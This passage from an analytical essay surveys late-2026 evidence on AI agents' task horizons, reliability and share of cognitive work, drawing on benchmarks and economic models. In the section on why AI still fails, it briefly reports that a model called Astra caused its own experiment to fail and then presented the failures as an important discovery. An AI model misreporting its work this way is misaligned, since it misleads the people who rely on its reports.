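In this example, the curve stretches but keeps the shape Ord gave it. Other kinds of repair, such as starting over when a reliable test at the end of a job exposes a failure, change the shape. An agent might also become more likely to fail as a job goes on, since Li and colleagues saw agents lose accuracy as their histories grew.

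Mistakes are discovered much sooner in programming than in law, so the same agent could reliably complete much longer tasks in programming even if it made mistakes equally often in both.

### Easy questions asked many times

An agent has to get many simple steps right to finish a long task. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested models on such steps in *Humanity's First Exam*. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One is how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

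The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, without tools. The five best answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, the researchers randomly drew four of a model's six answers to each of the four questions in a family, and calculated the chance that all 16 were right. A model that gets one of its 24 answers in a family wrong scores only 33% for that family. The five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%.

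Those five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, they would get 16 in a row right only 60% of the time. They actually managed it 86% of the time because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, as GPT-5's failures did on METR's tasks.

That consistency is less useful to an employer than it sounds, because it barely extends to similar questions. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants, so a manager who sees a model do one task correctly can't be sure it will do a near-identical one. Different models also tend to fail on the same question, which makes a second model a poor safeguard against such mistakes. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while the other three caused few failures.

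An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to fix these errors. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort reduced its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on vision questions. A model can check its arithmetic by writing it out again, but rereading its own description of a picture won't correct what it saw wrongly.

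The exam probably understates how reliable models are in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right on one try. They weren't tested on being right 16 times in a row, but if their errors were independent, they would manage it about 21% of the time.

Models are also improving quickly by this measure. Consistency rose from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra, closing more than half of the gap to 100%. Claude Fable rose from 50% to 74% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. These gains suggest that the unreliability of late 2026 is not a fixed property of transformers, although vision may improve more slowly than text.

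### Extrapolating the trend

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will reach that length in mid-2028. At the older rate of one doubling every 210 days (about seven months), it will reach it in early 2030. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the mid-2028 date moves by only about four months.

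At the recent pace, the 80% horizon would reach the same length as the 50% horizon 9 to 14 months later. It was about 5.5 times shorter for GPT-5 and 14 times shorter in the early estimate for Opus 4.6. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. The gap may be widening, given the estimate for Opus 4.6, but that estimate falls in the range where the old suite had few tasks left.

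Growth could also be faster than exponential. Doubling times have shortened from about 210 days to 110, and the repair formula gives a reason to expect them to keep shortening. If an agent's repair rate rises by ten percentage points each year, its horizon grows slowly at first and then much faster as the rate approaches 100%. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would also need faster-than-exponential growth, because its horizon would be infinite and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

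The record so far gives this view only modest support. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario, projected an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. A commenter replying to tdo called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against that curve, and Opus 4.6 was still at about an hour in February 2026. The shorter doubling times may come from a single change of pace, since Epoch AI found that one steeper line for reasoning models described METR's data well. Part of the earlier speed-up may also be an artefact. Models went from 4 to 30 minutes between 2023 and 2025, and according to Fithian's analysis, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the growth in 2026, which began well above 30 minutes.

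But simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Models had reached roughly 40 hours by November.

Ramez Naam argues that such horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared 80% horizons from benchmarks with those implied by data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. The benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, an agent with an 8-hour horizon on benchmarks would have a horizon of about 15 minutes on real work.

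Some of this gap comes from how the horizons were measured. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and METR's times come from people new to a project, whereas a company's staff already know theirs. A job that takes an insider 15 minutes might take a newcomer several hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. The difference between insiders and newcomers does not explain this as easily, because a constant difference would leave the growth rate unchanged. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do a company's ordinary work.

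### Long software tasks as evidence of generality

To finish a week-long task, an agent has to plan, keep track of what it has done and recover when something goes wrong. These skills are useful in most professions, so a rising horizon is evidence of growing general ability. It is also evidence against the view that small errors must add up and ruin long work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differ, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

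A field whose time horizon is 100 times shorter than software's would be at 24 minutes today. If that horizon grew at the same pace as software's, it would reach a working week in two years. We can't tell from METR's main suite whether it is growing that fast, because the suite mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a much narrower range than the worker-rated tasks in an MIT study. AGI in the strict sense requires long horizons in every kind of cognitive work, so the slowest field matters more than the fastest.

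METR's older tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

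The November update included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A result of zero gives no growth rate, so at least one more round of the same test is needed to tell whether models are getting better at designing research.

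## How much cognitive work AI can do now

Time horizons cover only a few technical fields, so they don't show how much of all cognitive work AI can do. Several groups have tried to measure that share directly. In February 2026, the best published scores ranged from 4% on one test to 74% on another, although both tests used AI models of the same generation. The two groups chose different work and judged it differently. A hypothetical job shows how much such choices can change the result.

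### Six answers for one job

Suppose a woman manages a building of 200 rented apartments. The table divides her 40-hour week into ten tasks and gives the hourly rate at which the owner could hire someone to do each one. She can use AI's work on seven of the tasks without edits. On three of those seven, its work is as good as an experienced manager's.

| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Usable without edits | As good as an experienced manager's |
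|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record rent payments | 4 | $20 | yes | yes |
| Answer routine emails | 8 | $20 | yes | yes |
| Write listings for empty apartments | 1 | $20 | yes | yes |
| Summarize inspection reports | 1 | $30 | yes | no |
| Write the monthly report to the owner | 3 | $30 | yes | no |
| Draft leases | 2 | $40 | yes | no |
| Compare repair quotes | 1 | $40 | yes | no |
| Settle disputes between tenants | 6 | $50 | no | no |
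| Decide which repairs can wait | 6 | $50 | no | no |
| Negotiate with contractors | 8 | $50 | no | no |

The share of her job that AI can do then has six values:

| Counted by | Usable without edits | As good as an experienced manager's |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70% | 30% |
| Hours | 50% | 33% |
| Wages | 33% | 17% |

Anyone who says that AI can do half of this job is counting hours and accepting adequate work. Counting by wages gives the lowest figures because the job's best-paid tasks are the ones AI can't do. In a software company, counting by wages might give the highest figures, since AI is good at programming and programmers earn more than most office staff.

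The example also assumes that AI either can or can't do a task, whereas real tests measure how often it succeeds. A 70% success rate could mean that AI always gets the same seven tasks out of ten right, so the manager can hand over those seven without checking the results. It could also mean that AI gets every task right seven times out of ten, in which case she has to check every result. Models fall between these extremes, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

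### Sixty thousand ratings of text-based work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026), is the broadest measurement so far, covering AI's work on more than 6,000 tasks. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened out those on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The researchers collected one or two concrete examples of each remaining task, and five of 41 models attempted each example. People who had done that kind of work then gave more than 60,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view the answer.

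A rating of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements of the task and the manager could use it as delivered. Mertens and colleagues call this "minimally sufficient" and treat it as their basic measure of automation. An answer rated 8 is as good as an average worker's, and one rated 9 is better.

| Standard | Share of answers that met it, all 41 models | Projected success rate by 2030, best models |
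|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than the average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

The best models did better than the middle column suggests. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, they gave minimally sufficient answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

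Mertens and colleagues assumed in their projection that the failure rate would keep halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. With a halving time of 2.5 years, a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would fall to about 9% by the beginning of 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow. But compute will probably keep growing at its present pace until at least 2028, so a slowdown would mainly affect the last part of the projection. A larger uncertainty is that the data end in 2025 and so exclude the models released in 2026.

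The projection also covers only work that a language model can do in text. AI succeeded on 69% of the sampled tasks in installation, maintenance and repair but only 49.8% in law. The sample left out purely physical repair tasks, so these figures don't show that AI is better at repair work than at legal work. The sample contains about a third of the 18,797 tasks that O\*NET lists. If AI could do 70% of the sampled tasks and nothing else, it could do about a quarter of the whole list. That estimate is too low for cognitive work, since many of the missing tasks are physical and others are suitable for AI but were not sampled. Still, the difference between 70% and a quarter shows how much a headline percentage depends on which tasks the sample includes.

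### Why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's

METR found that AI success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, but in the MIT data they fall much more gradually. In that data, the best models in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 67% of tasks that take a person six minutes and 44% of those that take five days. A year earlier, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take a person about four minutes.

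Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to both sets of data. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, the curve for their own data predicts 53% success on tasks ten times as long, while the curve for METR's data predicts 34%. They call the steeper pattern "crashing waves", because AI would go from nearly always failing at a kind of work to nearly always succeeding within a short time. They call the flatter pattern a "rising tide", in which AI gets gradually better at everything.

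Doubling times are misleading when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. In the MIT data, the length of task that the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 110 days. But making a task twice as long lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so each doubling means models succeed only about 2 points more often on tasks of a given length. For the same reason, requiring a higher success rate greatly shortens the tasks that models can do. At 80% success, the length never exceeded about five minutes.

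Errors in the estimated task times could flatten a curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's curve. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve, so those tasks explain little of the difference. Mertens and colleagues think a likelier reason is that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, usually have a definite right answer, while most office work has many acceptable ones.

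The task design probably matters as well. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for answers of at most 700 words. If a five-day task ends in two pages of text, the worker probably spent most of the week finding things out, and the model was given those findings in the prompt. The flat curve is therefore good evidence that AI can write up the result of a long task, but weak evidence that it can do the rest of the week's work.

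Larger models beat smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks, with only modest gains on long ones. Newer models beat older ones of similar size by about the same amount at every task length. If AI falls short mainly on long tasks, this favours "current approaches" in the wide sense over simply training larger models.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two other tests compared AI's results with a person's on whole pieces of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which covers 44 occupations, chosen because most of their work is digital, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a hospital supplier's client or a report on an insurance claim. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks,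 other experts in the same occupation ranked work by people and by AI without being told which was which.

In late 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro won 60%, tied 14% and lost 26%, so experts clearly preferred its work on these tasks. Several newer models have been released since, and OpenAI listed no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

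*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that clients had already paid for, mostly bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and musical arrangements. They took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took under 11.5. Human judges compare AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which AI does at least as well as the freelancer.

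The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise came from letting each agent work for up to 24 hours on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and from having a second agent criticize its drafts. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* ranking does not yet include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

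The two tests give very different results even for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although it used more reasoning on GDPval. The index's freelance projects are four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length doesn't seem to explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer and, if anything, rises slightly.

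The type of work explains more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index leans toward pictures, sound and 3D models because judges had to be able to see or hear the result. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

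Freelance projects also give an agent more ways to fail completely. A client who ordered a floor plan and three renderings will reject a delivery with one rendering missing, even if the floor plan is good. In an analysis that seems to date from the launch, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%.

Test conditions on the index were also worse in early 2026. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Better conditions did not close the gap, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% under them.

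The share of freelance projects an agent completes can also be very different from the share of the money it earns. The median project cost $200, but a few very expensive ones raised the average to over $600. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money.

How much labor either success rate would save depends on the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an expert reviews AI's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. With one attempt, the expected time per task is

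r + (1 − p) × h

where r is the time needed to review the work, p is the chance that it is acceptable, and h is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. If a GDPval task takes seven hours and an hour to review, a 74% success rate lowers the expert's time to 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. If a freelance project takes 29 hours and two hours to review, a 15.8% success rate lowers the time only to 26.4 hours, a saving of 9%.

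Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on both tests would not mean AI could replace whole professions. The tasks are self-contained, while real employees have to find out what to do, ask questions and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham expect people in these jobs to spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

Most kinds of work have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that they covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, or about 5%. Mercor, which makes benchmarks itself, left out those that AI has nearly mastered, so the true coverage is somewhat higher. Even so, any precise figure for the share of all cognitive work that AI can do is mostly extrapolation.

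### From passing tests to acceptable work

AI scores on software tasks can be much lower when human reviewers, rather than automated tests, judge the work. Because code can be tested automatically, many benchmarks count a change as a success if it passes the tests. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed such tests, and they would not have merged about half of them. This suggests that an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks produces acceptable changes on about 40%.

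Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also have to work with it later, so they may reject a working change that duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or makes the next change harder. The agents that METR examined dated from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may be smaller for current agents.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades each AI-written change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 53.3% for Astra on the main set of tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. The two versions contain different tasks, so the lower score on 2.0 doesn't show that models got worse. Astra scored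 much higher, 98%, on a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems.

OpenAI had told Astra to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files, so a short instruction can cover some of what maintainers want. If it can cover most of what they want, the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work will probably close quickly, at least in programming.

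In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found a similar gap in a research organization's daily work. They graded six models on jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, using Epoch AI's requirements for its own staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same outcome.

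The test's design partly explains this apparent share of zero. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the measured share will stay at zero as long as any tasks remain.

### Scoring abilities instead of work

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of measure, on which GPT-5 scored 57% against a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, drawing on a standard theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. Each of ten domains counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI by the paper's definition.

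| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
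| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term storage of new information. Critics of scaling point to the same weakness when they discuss learning on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues have scored only these two models, so the table does not reflect developments in 2026. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly do better at unfamiliar problems, given how it played the ARC-AGI-3 games.

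Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, so employers can't read 57% as a share of work. GPT-5 automated only 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. A job may need nine of the ten abilities at once, so weakness in one of them can spoil the work even if the others are excellent.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. He asks whether a system that can't keep anything it learns should get nearly full credit for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the domain scores. According to a commenter on Hong and colleagues' article, penalizing uneven abilities lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to roughly 24%.

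The total score can depend more on the choice of average than on the model. A geometric mean multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. If GPT-5 earned one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 49%, while its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither change describes such a small improvement sensibly. The separate domain scores are more informative than any total because they show what is missing.

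### Why AI still fails

The remaining failures have five main causes, and more scaling would not help equally with all of them.

Many failures on visual work come from poor perception, which is improving quickly. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing printed sheet music and from 83% to 96% on a test of computer-aided design. Better perception would also help developers use AI to check AI's work, since a judge that can't operate design software won't notice a fake rendering. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with people about older models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%.

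Memory matters most in work that builds on earlier work. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and models struggled to improve through repeated play. Astra, which came out two months later, can now use OpenAI's coding tool to keep notes through a long session and search everything that came before, so it is less likely to forget why an earlier repair failed. This helps within a project, but it isn't continual learning.

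Models fail at some tasks because they haven't been given the relevant facts. In Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a researcher went through his own emails and asked why AI couldn't have answered them. Replying to a message about a job required knowing whether he was interested and when he was free, and following up on a conversation required knowing what was said. Making the model larger wouldn't supply this information, but access to his calendar and notes might let even a smaller model write the replies. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the prompt contained less of the background. The MIT ratings probably overstate what AI would achieve in an ordinary office, because the researchers supplied the background themselves.

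Poor judgment is harder to fix, because the model has the facts but uses them badly. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited their output to too little text for them to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still drew a cluttered chart, while the staff designer drew a simple one.

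Progress on this kind of work may be slower. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, Astra scored 50.0% and its predecessor 47.4%, a much smaller gain than in reading music or computer-aided design. But one company's private test is weak evidence, and judgment has improved elsewhere. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe than those of earlier models because simple errors and invented facts no longer account for them.

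The definition of AGI covers only cognitive work, but many cognitive tasks depend on physical action. For example, an apartment building manager decides which repairs can wait partly by inspecting the boiler in person. AI may be able to make the same decision from a tenant's photograph if it is good enough, but if someone has to tap the pipe and listen, AI needs a person or a robot on site, however well it reasons about boilers.

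## Where the share could stop, and what follows if it stops near half

The apartment manager will keep half of her hours indefinitely if AI never learns to settle tenants' disputes or negotiate with contractors, but only for a few more years if those tasks just need a more capable model. Nobody can yet tell which is true of most cognitive work, but economists have worked out how each case would affect output and wages.

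### Tasks in order of the compute they need

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank everything people do at work by how much compute a machine needs to do it. Their tasks are much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. In their model, machines can at any moment do every task that needs less than a certain amount of compute, and that amount grows exponentially.

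Whether any work remains for people depends on how much compute the hardest tasks need. If that amount has a limit, machines will eventually be able to do every task. Korinek and Suh take this possibility seriously because the human brain has finite computing power. If there are instead always rarer tasks that need even more compute, machines will do more of the work each year but never all of it.

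New occupations do not create such a tail by themselves. Writing prompts for AI was a new job, but people already did each of its tasks: setting a goal, writing, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do all of these could also do the new job.

Korinek and Suh describe the long tail with a formula in which the remaining share falls as a power of compute:

remaining share = present remaining share × (growth in compute)^(−k)

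A smaller k means a longer tail. If AI can do half of cognitive work today, compute must grow by a factor of 10^(1/k) for the share it can't do to fall from 50% to 5%. The last column assumes that effective compute (hardware and algorithms together) keeps growing about elevenfold a year.

| k | Growth in compute needed | Time at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2 years |
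| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 9.5 years |

The times for small values of k are probably too short, because growth in compute is likely to slow between 2028 and 2031. If effective compute grew only 3.4-fold a year, the time in the last row would be 19 years.

### What evidence bears on k

Korinek and Suh assume values for k, which nobody has measured directly. But we can calculate the value of k that would match how AI's failure rate has fallen on the tests of professional work.

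| Test | Share of work that AI failed | Period | Implied k | Time from 50% to 5% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT ratings of text tasks | halves | every 2.5 years | 0.11 | 8 years |
| GDPval | from 52% to 26% | about half a year | 0.6 | 20 months |
| Remote Labor Index | from 97.5% to 84.2% | nine months | 0.08 | 12 years |

These estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, so they hardly narrow the question. They also count failed attempts rather than tasks beyond AI's reach. Better test conditions explain some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, and two GDPval scores are weak evidence of a trend.

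Past automation was far slower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell by about 1.7% a year, and at that pace it would take 133 years to fall from 50% to 5%. They got the shares by asking ChatGPT, which they call the weakest part of their results. Most of that automation also came from machines with no general abilities, so it is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread through cognitive work.

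A lasting stop would look different from a long tail only after some time. Suppose some tasks will never yield to more compute, and call their share F, for floor. The formula becomes

remaining share = F + (present remaining share − F) × (growth in compute)^(−k)

The table compares a long tail that has no floor with a floor of 30%.

| Growth in compute | No floor, k = 0.1 | Floor of 30%, k = 0.3 |
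|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 40% | 40% |
| 100 times | 32% | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 20% | 31% |

The cases with and without a floor are identical after a tenfold increase, and after a hundredfold increase they differ by less than the tests can reliably detect. A forecaster who is sure in 2026 that a floor does or does not exist must therefore have some reason other than the trend.

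AI's share of cognitive tasks could stop short of all of them for several reasons. More compute can't supply a fact that nobody has given the model, and it can't do physical work such as tapping a boiler's pipes. Korinek and Suh add that society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, even if machines could do them. That would limit the share of work AI does but not its abilities, so it is no obstacle to AGI.

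### A forecast of a lasting stop

Thane Ruthenis published one of the most detailed forecasts that current approaches will stop short of AGI, *A Bear Case*, on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. He expected language models to be very useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, but he expected no known way of improving them to lead to AGI. He thought someone would probably find a different approach to AGI in the 2030s.

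Ruthenis argued that models can solve only problems whose solutions are in their training data, or problems very similar to those. This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. He wrote that genuine agency requires staying on course when a job has become far more complex than anything the model has memorized. He expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at fixed tasks, but thought they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside those tasks.

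| Forecast in March 2025 | Events by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger base models will bring only subtle improvements | Fair for the models OpenAI sold in 2025, but prediction then improved much faster in 2026 |
| Agents will keep losing their way in long tasks | The best models finish about half of software tasks that take a person a working week |
| Models can solve only problems close to their training data | Models found proofs that contradicted expert opinion and learned unfamiliar games efficiently |
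| Reinforcement learning will not carry over to work that is hard to check | The largest gains are still in mathematics and software, and models do much worse at designing research |

The forecast about agents has been the least accurate. Even Cotra, who expected rapid progress, underestimated how fast agents would improve. Ruthenis also argued that if language models had even a slight capacity for autonomy, the simplest agent programs of 2023 would have brought it out. But GPT-6 Astra's score on new games rose by more than 30 points when OpenAI changed only the software around the model, so weak results from a crude program are not much evidence of what the model can do.

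Ruthenis's forecast about hard-to-check work has held up much better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports faster progress than its author expected, but the title limits the claim to software engineering tasks with easily verified results. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to work on those tasks, though he did not expect it to produce agents that could handle such large jobs.

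Ruthenis made one exception to his forecast. If mathematics were solved, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close enough to his exception that the forecast needs a new defence, even though the proof does not mean that mathematics is solved.

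That defence is strongest without the claim about agency and with only the claim about checking. On this view, AI will come to do nearly all the work that a program can score and some of the rest, then stop. It could plausibly stop near half of cognitive work, but the argument gives no reason to expect half rather than 30% or 80%. Anyone who holds this view must also explain why no one will ever find reliable ways to judge other work, when developers have strong financial reasons to look for them.

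### Half as a point on the way

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats 50% as a point AI passes during a short transition. He asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess, given in a summary titled *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system.

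Davidson interpolates the shares between 20% and 100%. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, AI reaches 50% with about 32 times the compute of the 20% system. Reaching 100% then takes another 316-fold increase, or about two years and five months at the present pace. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects going from 20% to 100% to take about three years. The four tenfold increases would take 3.8 years at today's pace, but he expects a shorter time partly because he thinks AI will speed up AI research.

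In the long-tail formula, a gap of this size means k is about 0.5 if we treat 99% as the whole. This is near the GDPval estimate and several times higher than the other two. But the 10,000 is Davidson's 2023 judgment, and it assumes that AI can do every cognitive task given enough compute. His gap is therefore an estimate of how far away AGI is if there is no floor, and it can't be used to show that there is none.

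Even a finite requirement may be out of reach for a long time. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI is 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2030, that run would equal about 10³⁴ calculations with 2020 algorithms, roughly 85 times too few. If they become six times as efficient every year, it would equal about 10³⁷, which is more than enough. Someone who accepts Davidson's framework can therefore still expect a long wait after 2030 if the slower rate of algorithmic progress is right.

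A position between Davidson's and Ruthenis's is that transformers will stop short of AGI but help find their successor. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) takes this view and predicts a better design in 2 to 10 years, probably nearer 2. In that case, there might be no visible plateau even though current approaches had a ceiling.

### Why the remaining tasks limit output

More than half of England's workers once farmed, and machines now do most of that work, but nobody would say farm machines produce half of today's economic value. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025) uses this example to argue that AI counts as doing half of all work only if it still does half after the economy has adjusted. A commenter replied that the adjusted figure can mislead, because someone in 1800 who learned that farm machinery is a small share of the 2025 economy would conclude that the machinery had hardly mattered.

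Both points follow from how tasks depend on each other. When machines make one kind of work very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and value moves to whatever is still scarce. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. When σ is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. When σ is between 0 and 1, every task is still essential, but plenty of one partly makes up for a shortage of another.

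Korinek and Suh use a σ of 0.5 in most of their examples. With equally important tasks, output is then

output = 1/(average of 1/y)

where y is the amount of each task that gets done. If people do one unit of every task, output is 1. Now suppose AI does half of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free.

1. For the tasks that AI does, 1/y falls to zero. The average over all tasks falls from 1 to 0.5, so output doubles.
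2. The people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, and twice as much of each remaining task gets done. There 1/y falls to 0.5, the average falls to 0.25, and output reaches 4.

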